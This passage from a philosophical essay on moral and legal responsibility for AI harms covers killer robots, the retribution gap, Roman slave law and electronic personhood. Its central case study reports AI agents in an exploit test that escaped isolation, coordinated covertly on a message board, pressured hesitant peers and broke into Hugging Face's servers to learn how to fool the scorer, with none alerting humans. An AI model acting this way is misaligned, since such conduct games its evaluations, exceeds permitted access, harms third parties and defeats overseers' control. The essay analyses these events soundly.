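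Backups also weaken deterrence, because an android that regards its backup as itself has little reason to fear the furnace. Ten years in prison would not work well either if the android were switched off throughout, since it would notice no gap when it woke. But protecting the public becomes easier, because the company could correct the Thursday backup and every other android with the same training in an afternoon, and nobody would think it had punished thousands of innocent machines.

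### Sparrow's argument about killer robots

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines a military aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence. It deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. There was no targeting error. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or wanted revenge for other robots. If a human pilot had done this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow's argument is roughly this:

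1. It is wrong to use a weapon if there is typically nobody we can fairly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. Once a weapon makes its own decisions, we cannot fairly hold its programmers responsible for them.
3. We cannot fairly hold the commanding officer responsible for them either.
4. We cannot hold the machine responsible, because we cannot punish it.
5. So it is wrong to use weapons that make their own decisions.

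Sparrow defends the first premise on the grounds that we owe the enemy respect. He argues that killing people with a weapon whose actions nobody can be held responsible for treats them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why they died.

The programmers would be at fault if they had been careless. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, they cannot predict everything it will choose. Sparrow thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

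Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He thinks it becomes unfair when the weapon chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders then influence the weapon's actions but don't determine them.

The remaining candidate for punishment is the machine itself. A court could withhold its wages, if it earned any, or confine, damage or destroy it. Sparrow argues that none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that moved us. We would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that machines will ever meet this condition. He also argues that sending one that did to war would defeat the purpose of using machines, because its death would be as bad as a human soldier's.

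Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make too many of their own decisions for a commander to control them, but understand too little to deserve punishment. He expects robots to remain in this position for the foreseeable future. In 2004, Andreas Matthias had called the general problem a responsibility gap.

The comparison with child soldiers seems to weaken Sparrow's case. A warlord who gives a ten-year-old a rifle and sends him into a village is to blame for what follows, all the more because the child is innocent. Sparrow could say the warlord is to blame for sending the child, not for each killing. But if the warlord knew that children with rifles shoot villagers, blaming him for sending the child covers most of what we want to blame him for. The same is true of a commander who launches an aircraft knowing it may bomb people who surrender.

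Sparrow's argument is stronger when nobody could have expected the atrocity. But he accepts that any war will include some deaths for which nobody is responsible, and objects only to weapons that typically cause such deaths. If a weapon typically committed atrocities, commanders would soon learn to expect them and would be to blame for using it.

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that responsibility is the crucial question. On their view, as Cogley explains it, an army may use autonomous weapons if they endanger civilians less than an all-human army would and the risk is as low as technology allows. Likewise, if a bridge built to survive a 500-year storm collapses in a 1,000-year storm, nobody is to blame, and building it was not wrong. Cogley objects that an army could pass the same test by training its soldiers better, and we would still ask whether a soldier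 who committed a war crime deserved punishment. He is right, but it would not follow that the army was wrong to send the soldier.

### The retribution gap

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, turns from war to everyday machines such as self-driving cars. His argument is roughly this:

1. When someone gets hurt, people look for a guilty party to punish.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more harm.
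3. Often neither the robot nor the people who made it will deserve punishment.
4. So people will want retribution and have no suitable target for it.

Compensation is a smaller problem, because a company can be required to pay without proof of fault, or an insurance fund can pay the victims. Retribution is harder because it requires someone who intended the harm, or was at least reckless or grossly negligent. When hundreds of programmers work on a robot, each may be only slightly at fault for something terrible it does.

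Danaher considers whether people might satisfy themselves by punishing the robot. In the British sitcom *Fawlty Towers*, the hotel owner Basil Fawlty shouts at his broken-down car and thrashes it with a branch. Danaher thinks we would be fooling ourselves if we did this to robots, and that manufacturers might design robots to attract blame that belonged to the company. He also considers making senior managers answer for whatever their robots do, as commanders answer for their troops, but that can be unjust too. After the Second World War, the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita was executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, though he allegedly had not known about them.

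Danaher predicts that the retribution gap will tempt people to find scapegoats, and that some will lose faith in the courts and take revenge themselves. The gap could also help reformers who want to replace retribution with other aims. He does not argue that we should stop building robots.

As Danaher acknowledges, someone who believes in retribution need not see any injustice here, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. The gap is between the punishment people want and what anyone deserves. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) goes further, arguing against trusting the intuitions that create the gap. People can be just as angry after an earthquake, and sometimes a builder is at fault for using bad concrete. When nobody did anything wrong, the right response is to explain that to the victims, even if it doesn't satisfy them.

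### Whether to punish a machine anyway

Cogley thinks a machine could deserve blame and something very like punishment without being able to suffer. Robots that work among people will need to learn from criticism, and he calls the state that makes this possible "machine guilt". This state, which need not be painful, represents that the robot did wrong and how serious the wrong was, and it changes how the robot judges similar acts in future.

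In Cogley's version of Sparrow's case, the aircraft bombs the soldiers because other enemy troops had recently faked a surrender. He thinks the aircraft deserves blame if it can recognise and admit that this was wrong, and change. The army could then disable or destroy it to condemn what it did. Cogley concedes that this may not strictly be punishment, because it harms nobody, so he writes "punishment*". He argues that it could still deter, teach and condemn, and would be less morally objectionable than punishing a human being. He thinks that if it lacks only the pleasure of hurting the wrongdoer, we should give up that pleasure.

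But Cogley also says engineers could design a robot to correct itself as soon as someone told it it had done wrong. Punishing it would then teach it nothing more, and destroying it would waste what it had learned. The best remaining reason for punishment is to condemn the act publicly.

Hu (2019) proposes in *Robot Criminals* that a robot could be a criminal if it can make moral decisions, act on them and communicate its reasons. Condemnation is central to the proposal. Calling such a robot a criminal when it falls below society's minimum moral standards would censure the act and could ease the victims' distress. In *Robot Criminal Liability Revisited*, Hu (2018) gives the example of a robot doctor that refuses to resuscitate a dying patient, John, against his and his family's wishes, because it reasons that he has only a 0.1% chance of living another week. Even if no programmer was careless,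 John's family might want a court to declare that the decision was not the robot's to make. Hu would still hold manufacturers, trainers and owners responsible for their own crimes, and thinks that prosecuting the robot might help to identify those at fault.

Abbott and Sarch, in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, agree that the case for punishing machines is coherent. The law already punishes companies, and sometimes people without proof of a guilty mind. Punishing AI might also deter some harms and express condemnation. But they conclude that it is not justified, because it could have serious drawbacks and would require radical changes to the law. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability so that more people have to pay compensation.

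In John's case, a court could order the hospital to pay and state publicly that the robot should have respected his wishes. The family would get much of what Hu wants for them without anyone having to prove that the robot was a moral agent. Abbott and Sarch's approach seems better while that remains so hard to prove. But it would look odd if the robot clearly were responsible, since we would not fine a hospital for a murder by a human doctor and ignore the doctor.

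### Blame without punishment

Sparrow assumes that a fitting target of blame is "consequently" a fitting target of punishment. But we often blame people without punishing them. If a man repeats a friend's secret, the friend may demand an explanation and stop confiding in him. This might hurt him, but she need not intend that, and she would still be holding him responsible even if he didn't care. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon treats blame as mainly a change in how we relate to someone who has damaged a relationship with us.

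Distrusting a machine or seeking an explanation from it may not show that it is responsible. People also stop trusting a ladder with a broken rung, and engineers look for an explanation in an error log, but neither the ladder nor the log is responsible for anything.

An android that could explain its actions would be different. It might say that it broke the guest's wrist because it thought he had a knife, which might be an excuse, or because it disliked him, which would make things worse. It might also accept that it should have called upstairs, and do so the next time. Someone would have to check that these answers were true, as with any machine's reports about its own thinking.

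Sparrow says that the families of dead soldiers are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. A machine that could explain itself truthfully might meet part of this demand, because it could give the families the reasons whether or not it could suffer.

An explanation and a loss of trust would seem very little to a woman whose husband the android had murdered. But a murderer who escapes to a country where no court can reach him is just as responsible as one in prison, so the android could be to blame even if we can't punish it. Véliz's argument is a better reason to excuse an unfeeling machine, because it concerns what the machine could understand when it acted, not what anyone could do to it afterwards.

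Blame of this kind can also end when the wrongdoer earns back people's trust. Adam Link's rescue of the girl makes more sense as a way of earning trust than as a defence against a murder charge. It gave people who feared him a reason to trust him, but the reason to acquit him was that Dr. Link had died by accident.

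## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: harm that no owner intended

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents were language models that could run programs and use other tools to carry out long tasks. The break-in actually happened, whereas Adam Link had not killed anyone and nobody has built the aircraft in Sparrow's argument. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI had trained the agents and was also running them, so there was no separate maker or owner for it to blame.

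### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, the company ran the test, ExploitGym, in an environment intended to isolate the agents from the internet. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent had to attack a practice program through one particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The agents were told that any other route would count as a failure.

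Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, so they should not have been able to communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents set up a message board inside the company's systems. The three investigators, who work for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to analyse. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

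Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied private code. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected to tests of this kind, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive was to find out how the scoring program worked. The agents had already discovered how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool it. In fact, the scorer did not check how they had obtained the flags, so they could have passed by handing in the ones they already had.

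The agents were pursuing a goal their owner had set, but by means the owner had not allowed, like the android that silences a shouting guest by grabbing him. The break-in was therefore neither a malfunction nor a considered refusal.

### Which conditions the agents met

The investigators write about what the agents wanted and believed, and it is easiest to follow them before asking whether they are entitled to.

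The best evidence that the agents had goals is that some of them changed course when they learned something relevant. One agent, which had assigned work to hundreds of others, hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs it had to attack. When the agents it sent to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, which suggests that its goal was probably to reach those programs.

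The agents also had alternatives, since any of them could have reported that its task was impossible. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes others that declined to take part. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in.

The refusals show that an agent of this kind could refuse, but not quite that the agents that attacked could have. Two copies of a model can behave differently because they have read different messages, or because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If only chance made one copy refuse and another join in, the case raises the same problem as the toy android, which kept the key when the number in its memory was 3 and handed it over when the number was 4.

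As for control, objections sometimes changed what the agents did. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when another replied that this would be manipulating a real person. Another agent kept using its stolen access but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. However, Wijk and colleagues found that such scruples rarely made much difference.

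Pressure from other agents often made more difference. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. Such a message would be a poor excuse for a human, since a colleague can't authorise a burglary. It would be a slightly better one for an agent that had been trained to cooperate with other agents but not taught whose instructions to distrust.

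Many of the agents knew that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but found none that did so. So the agents seem to have known what they were doing, what would probably follow and what else they could do. That is most of what John would have needed to know about the treadmill button. It is less clear whether they understood why breaking into someone's computers is wrong. Some of them called it unethical, but Véliz would say that nothing without feelings could understand the word.

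### What the records show

The evidence for all this is mainly text that the models produced while they worked. Calling this text reasoning assumes that it helped cause what the agents did. That is plausible here because agents often wrote down a plan and then carried it out. But a model's account of its own thinking can be incomplete or wrong.

There was also far too much text for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They warn that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents look better than they were. They also can't rule out that it lied to them. They did not have time to check its classification of the agents' motives in detail. They based their finding that agents knew the attack was out of bounds on a sample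 of 10 to 30 transcripts, though the evidence in it was strong.

A follower of Searle could describe the same records without mentioning beliefs or aims, by saying that a program produced text that classed the attack as outside the task and then produced the commands for carrying it out. Even on this description, the output distinguished between what was allowed and what was forbidden, and the distinction seldom affected what happened next. That is enough for an engineer to see that the system is dangerous. Blaming the agents also requires believing that something in them understood the distinction and disregarded it, and the transcripts can't establish that.

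It is also unclear how many wrongdoers there would be, since nearly all the attackers were copies of one model. If blame depends on what an act shows about the agent, as Altehenger and colleagues suggest, then 700 copies attacking would seem to show something bad about the character they share. But the agent that refused was probably another copy, with the same character. Perhaps the attack mainly shows how that character behaves in a crowd, which is a familiar problem with people too.

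### What OpenAI accepted as its own failing

OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred", and its two accounts list a series of missed warnings:

- **May:** Agents in training began leaving each other messages and found ways onto the internet. By late the same month, an internal team had noticed examples of both.
- **27 June:** A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a company system as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
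- **4 July:** The agents' activity put the same system out of service. OpenAI repaired and rebuilt it, and restarted the tests on 7 July.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents four days later.

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or did not realise how much it mattered. The company had software that could read models' reasoning and flag dangerous behaviour, but had not applied it to these tests. It estimates that the current version, which includes improvements made after the incident, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded the model for cheating and for probing systems it was not supposed to touch.

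In the technical report, OpenAI says that with hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the shorter account, published the same day, it goes further and admits fault, saying that they "should have".

### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap for learning machines in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office building and one day leaves an executive stuck for so long that he misses an important meeting. No part of the lift is broken, and nobody programmed it to do this. In outline, Matthias reasons as follows:

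1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have control over it, which requires being able to predict how it will behave.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict how it will behave.
3. So they are not responsible for what it does.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

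He did not expect society to give such machines up, so he thought it would have to face the gap.

Whether the fourth step is true depends on the disputes about consciousness and design discussed in the cases of Ava and Maeve. If List and Semler are right, the step could one day be false for some machines. But it is doubtful at best that the agents in this case can be blamed, so it is reasonable to grant the step here and examine the premises about people.

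The second premise is true of the particular act, since nobody at OpenAI predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves and attack Hugging Face in the second week of July. The premise is less convincing as a claim about what anyone could have known, because the agents learned from one another during the test by exchanging messages that OpenAI could have read. People who can't predict what a machine will do next week may still be able to watch it and stop it, and the first premise leaves out this kind of control.

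A bigger problem with the first premise is that we often blame people for things they could not have predicted in detail. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care against a risk that one foresaw or should have foreseen. In 1958, workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole while a boy was playing there, and the explosion that followed burned him badly. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that nobody could have foreseen the explosion. It still held the workmen's employer liable, because anyone could have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child. The ruling makes moral as well as legal sense, because the workmen did not need to predict an explosion to know that they should not leave the lamps unattended.

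So the first premise is plausible only if it means that people must be able to foresee the *kind* of thing a machine might do. The second premise then has to mean that they can't foresee even that, which is a much stronger claim.

### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack

Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on how it is described. A critic could call any harm foreseeable by describing it only as something going wrong, and OpenAI could call this attack unforeseeable by describing it in enough detail. A sensible middle course is to use the description that would have called for the missing precautions. In this case, it is that agents stuck on an impossible task might leave the test environment and misuse other people's systems to cheat. Anyone who took that risk seriously would have monitored the agents and stopped the run when they began to communicate. Those precautions would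 probably have prevented the attack, whichever company the agents had chosen.

There is strong evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen this much. It had known for about a decade that AI systems find unintended ways to score well. ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible by the intended route. In May, agents had already used Hugging Face users' exposed logins to create material on the company's site, although it is not clear that anyone at OpenAI noticed at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

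In its defence, OpenAI calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". It had tested the environment, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. Warnings also look more obvious in hindsight, so a fair judgement of negligence has to depend on what a careful person would have made of them at the time. But on 27 June the staff on call did see that the agents were doing something OpenAI had not intended, and they let the run continue.

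OpenAI was therefore probably negligent in the moral sense. It is harder to say which people were. The team that saw the message board in May and the leaders who restarted the tests in July each knew some of the relevant facts, much like the security officials and engineers behind HAL's mission. The staff on call may have followed the rules they had. As with the Therac-25, the organisation may be more clearly to blame than anyone in it.

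California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that this was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. A coalition of state attorneys general had earlier demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta told reporters the attacks were the predictable result of OpenAI's culture, though they had evoked "science fiction fantasies".

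The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and also says that the models "do not behave predictably". These claims are consistent, though Matthias would have to call them contradictory. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a town can foresee that it will hurt somebody without being able to predict whom.

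An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). A risk that every lab has identified is foreseeable, though OpenAI may have a fair complaint about being the one sued.

California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and created a public nuisance. The state wants a court to order changes and impose penalties, but the case will not settle who deserves blame. California also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times, though IBTimes UK notes that this does not mean 80 successful attacks. No court has yet tested these claims.

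The case for a real gap would be stronger if the break-in had happened in early May, before the agents had given any warning. Even then, OpenAI would have known that models cheat, but it might reasonably have thought the isolated environment would contain the results. Some philosophers think people would be responsible even in that case.

### Nyholm, Köhler and Porter on the people in charge

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm describes the acts of AI systems as collaborations that humans start and supervise. He argues that we should judge them as we judge people who act together under someone's authority. If an adult and a child do something dangerous that the adult initiated and supervised, we hold the adult responsible, although the child acted too. OpenAI likewise set the goal, started the agents and had the power to stop them.

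The agents certainly collaborated with one another in July, but nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was going on, so it would be strange to say that the company took part in it. Nyholm can reply that a lifeguard who isn't watching the pool still has the job of watching it. That is a good reason to blame the company for failing to supervise the agents, but the idea of collaboration adds little to it.

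Sebastian Köhler objects to Nyholm in *Instrumental Robots* (2020). He accepts that AI systems may be agents of a kind that works under human supervision, but denies that people and machines really act together. He thinks people use such systems as instruments, and that we should look to this use to find what makes people responsible. Something can be both an agent and an instrument, as a sheepdog is for a shepherd.

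Köhler's view suits the case better, since OpenAI was using the agents to take a measurement, though not to break into Hugging Face. If a shepherd's dog runs off and kills a neighbour's hens, whether we blame the shepherd depends on whether the dog had chased hens before and whether he had shut the gate. Köhler's view explains why we look to the user first, but whether we blame the user still depends largely on what the user could have foreseen.

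In her doctoral thesis, *Moral Responsibility for Unforeseen Harms Caused by Autonomous Systems*, Zoë Porter argues that the people who decided to delegate a task to a machine are responsible for the unforeseen harm it causes, even if they later neither controlled the machine nor knew what it was doing. But they deserve blame only if the purpose of delegating did not justify the risk they imposed on others.

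OpenAI had a good reason to test its models, since it wanted to find out how dangerous they were before releasing them. If it had taken every reasonable precaution and the agents had still escaped, Porter could say that the company was responsible for the break-in but not to blame for it. In fact, OpenAI is harder to excuse, because it could have measured the same abilities with its monitoring software switched on, and a good purpose doesn't justify a risk that could have been much smaller.

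### Tigard, and what counts as a gap

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that there is any responsibility gap. Holding someone responsible can mean judging their character, asking them to justify themselves, or penalizing them. Tigard argues that these practices are flexible enough to cope with learning machines. We can demand explanations from the people who build and use a machine, and can sometimes correct or restrict the machine itself.

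Much of this happened after the break-in. Outside investigators questioned OpenAI's researchers, and the company explained itself in public and shut down the research model. But people who worry about a responsibility gap usually fear that nobody will deserve *blame*. If nobody did, an explanation from a blameless company would be useful but wouldn't fill the gap. Tigard shows that we would still have ways to respond, but not that anyone would deserve blame.

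Herman Veluwenkamp argues in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) that the usual concept of a responsibility gap conflates cases where it is hard to find out who is responsible with cases where nobody is responsible, although somebody ought to be. The July break-in looks much more like the first kind. Wijk and colleagues agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or how well it investigated the incident, so most of what the public knows about who ignored which warning comes from OpenAI, though a court might be able to find out more.

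Maximilian Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility: No Gap, but Abundance* (2025), arguing that many people are typically responsible for a harm that AI causes and that the practical difficulty is dealing with so many of them. Here they might include the people who designed the training, those who left the monitoring off and those who restarted the tests. This fits Zimmerman's point that there is no fixed amount of blame to divide.

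### Taking responsibility without fault

People sometimes answer for harm that was not their fault. Bernard Williams gave the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child without being at fault. We would tell the driver not to blame himself, but we would think less of him if he felt no worse than a bystander. He might visit the parents or offer to help them, and this would be more than a stranger's kindness.

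Kiener applies a similar idea to AI in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022). He argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm by an AI system by declaring, before or after the harm, that they will answer for it, much as someone can make an act permissible by consenting to it. They then have a duty to explain themselves to the victims and respond to their complaints. Kiener does not think people can make themselves deserve punishment in this way.

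This would be a good policy for a company that releases agents it can't fully predict. Even if OpenAI had been blameless, Hugging Face would have been entitled to more than sympathy. But "we take responsibility" can mean either that the company did wrong or that it is volunteering to clean up after an accident, so a company that was at fault could use the phrase to make itself look generous. The victims need to know whether the company is admitting fault.

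### Whether some gaps are welcome

Danaher, who warned that people would want retribution and find nobody to punish, has also argued that some responsibility gaps are good. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) considers decisions in which every option involves a serious moral loss. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will wrong or fail somebody whatever she does, and may feel guilty for the rest of her life. If a machine made the choice, nobody would have to live with that guilt. Danaher accepts that letting machines decide has drawbacks, and does not recommend it for every hard decision.

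Someone would still have to choose the machine and decide what it should take into account, so the burden might only move to a committee that never meets the patients. That could be an improvement, since the committee would have more time to think than a doctor on a night shift. But this argument does not help OpenAI, because its staff did not face a tragic choice on 27 June. If they had stopped the run, they would have lost some test results.

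## Slave law and present statutes: who answers for property that acts by itself

A court can make OpenAI pay for the July break-in without deciding whether its agents were capable of wrongdoing. Roman law let people own animals and other people, so judges have dealt with property that acts by itself for more than two thousand years. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) recounts that in 1981 the political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig looked at the law on slaves, dangerous animals and children for clues about how courts might treat robots. Slaves were human beings, so the comparison can mislead badly. But their history shows what happens when the law treats someone as both property and an agent with duties.

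### Paying for the slave's wrong or handing him over

If a Roman slave stole something or injured someone, the victim could bring a "noxal" action against the owner. An owner who lost could either pay the damages or surrender the slave to the victim. W. W. Buckland's *The Roman Law of Slavery* traces this rule to private vengeance. Victims first took revenge, then began to accept money instead, and finally gained a right to the money unless the owner gave up the slave.

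Under Roman law, an owner whose slave did wrong could either pay for the damage or hand the slave over to the victim. Roman lawyers defended this choice on the grounds that a slave's wrong should never cost the owner more than the slave was worth. Suppose a slave worth 20 gold coins burned down a farmer's barn worth 100. The owner could hand him over, and the farmer had to bear the remaining loss of 80.

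An owner who knew what the slave was doing and could have prevented it lost this protection and owed the full amount. The jurists discussed an owner who watched from across a river while his slave hurt somebody. He could still surrender the slave, because he couldn't have stopped him. Under one statute, a slave who did wrong on his owner's orders had an excuse, because the owner could have killed him for refusing.

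In Roman law, liability for a slave's wrong followed the slave. If the owner sold him before the victim sued, the new owner was liable, and if the owner freed him, the former slave was liable himself. Lawyers therefore accepted that the slave was the wrongdoer, and his status determined only whom the victim could sue.

The jurists distinguished animals from slaves. The owner of an ox that gored someone could also pay or surrender it, but the jurists said that a creature without reason could cause damage without committing a wrong. A bear that escaped stopped being anyone's property, so its victims could not sue the former owner under this rule. The officials in charge of the streets filled some of the gap by forbidding people to keep bears and lions near public roads and making the keeper pay for injuries.

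A Roman lawyer would have had to decide whether the hotel android was more like a slave or an ox, which depends on whether the android could do wrong. But in either case, the hotelier could have chosen to pay damages or hand over the android.

### The peculium

Romans also let slaves run businesses. A slave in trade usually had a peculium, a fund he managed as his own, although in law it belonged to his master. It could include land, debts customers owed him and other slaves.

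The jurist Gaius explains in his *Fourth Commentary* that how much a creditor could recover depended on the master's part in the deal. A master who had ordered the deal, or had put the slave in charge of the ship or shop involved, owed the whole debt. If the slave had acted without the master's consent, the master owed only what he had gained from the deal, plus whatever was in the peculium. For example, if a slave borrowed ten gold coins, spent five on repairing his master's roof and gambled away the rest, and the peculium held three coins, the lender could recover eight.

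*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes a "digital peculium", under which an AI agent could operate only with registered capital or insurance to cover the harm it might do. But the Roman peculium was a fund mainly for contracts, and people whom a slave had injured used the noxal action instead. A lender can ask about the fund before lending, but a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot had no chance to check what its owner had set aside, so limiting her compensation to that amount is much harder to justify.

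The Roman fund was also not very secure. According to *The Digest or Pandects*, a sixth-century collection of Roman legal writing, the master could take the peculium back, and debts the slave owed him came out of it before other creditors received anything. A modern version would have to put the money out of the owner's reach. It would also have to keep track of the agent. *A Pragmatic View* points out that an agent facing a penalty might copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as dishonest directors abandon an indebted company and start another.

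Legal History Blog's *Fleckner on Peculium* (2013) reports that no surviving source shows Romans using the peculium to invest jointly in large businesses, as some historians have thought they did, and that the rules were poorly suited to it. So the Roman example is weak evidence that similar funds could support an economy of AI agents.

### United States v. Amy

In 1859, Amy, an enslaved woman from Patrick County, Virginia, stood trial for stealing a letter from a post office. Under a federal statute, "any person" who did so faced two to ten years in prison. The jury found her guilty. In *United States v. Amy*, the court then had to decide whether she was a "person" under the statute.

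John Howard, the lawyer for Amy's owner, accepted that she was a human being but argued that in law she was purely property, with no rights and therefore no legal duties. He said a court could not fine her, because she could not own anything, or take away her liberty, because she had none. If she had a right to a jury of her equals, he said, the jurors would have to be twelve slaves, which he expected the judges to find absurd. He also argued that imprisoning her would take her labour from her owner, Samuel Hairston, without compensating him.

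Howard said that Virginia could punish Amy under its own laws, and that she ought to be whipped and sent back to work. The prosecutor replied by asking the judges to look at her. He said that she was beyond doubt a human being, and that nobody had claimed she was of unsound mind.

Chief Justice Roger Taney refused to order a new trial. Two years earlier, in the *Dred Scott* case, he had ruled that black Americans descended from slaves could not be citizens of the United States. He now held that a slave was still a person whom the government could punish, and pointed out that the Constitution used the word "person" for slaves. He added that if the statute did not cover slaves, a criminal could train one to rob the mail and go unpunished himself, because a slave could not testify against him.

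Taney wrote that a slave had a "twofold character" as property and as a person, and that as a person "he is bound to obey the law". He also decided that the Constitution did not require the government to compensate Hairston, because it was punishing Amy for a crime and not taking her for public use. But he doubted that a court could imprison a slave for failing to pay a fine, since a slave could not legally have any money.

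### What the comparison shows and where it fails

Taney's ruling shows that a court can impose a person's duties on someone while denying her a person's rights. Howard's argument that duties and rights go together had some merit, because it is unfair to demand obedience from someone whom the law treats as a thing. He used it to protect a slaveholder by arguing that Amy should go back to her owner, but the right conclusion was that she should be free.

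The ruling also shows why a thing's legal classification is poor evidence of what the thing is like. Howard and Taney disagreed about what a statute meant, but neither doubted that Amy could understand what stealing was. People do disagree about an android's mental capacities, and looking at it would not settle whether it has beliefs, feelings or values of its own.

The comparison between slaves and machines fails on personhood. Slavery was wrong because its victims were people, and everyone who dealt with them had overwhelming evidence of that. It doesn't follow that owning a machine wrongs it, or that denying that today's machines are persons repeats the slaveholders' mistake.

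The comparison is more relevant if a machine does meet the conditions for responsibility. Suppose Roy Batty's makers had asked a court to condemn him as a murderer, then claimed compensation for the loss of valuable equipment. They would have been asking for Taney's arrangement, which would treat Roy as a person when he did wrong and as property when they wanted to sell him. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that machines with an unclear status could revive the legal confusion that slavery caused in Rome and America, and reopen violent disputes over who counts as a person.

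### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution asking the European Commission to consider a new legal status for the most advanced robots, which might eventually become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution also listed other options, such as compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

A legal person is something that can have legal rights or duties. It doesn't need a mind. In the same year, for example, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person. So the Parliament could propose electronic persons without believing that robots were conscious or morally responsible.

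In 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter to the European Commission against giving robots legal personhood. They thought the European Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction. They argued that a robot with the legal status of a human being would acquire human rights, such as rights to dignity and to pay. They also argued that a robot could not have the legal status of a company, because human beings represent and direct a company.

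The worry about human rights is not very convincing, because lawmakers can grant some rights without others. A company can own a house but can't vote or marry. The point about companies is more serious. The Parliament itself abandoned the proposal in October 2020, when it resolved that AI systems did not need legal personality, and no EU law has made a machine an electronic person.

### Whether a machine is like a company

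Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company can be an agent in its own right, with judgements that differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors agree that their hotel should keep its android only if the android is safe and the guests like it.

| | Is it safe? | Do guests like it? | Should the hotel keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | No | No |
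| Second director | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

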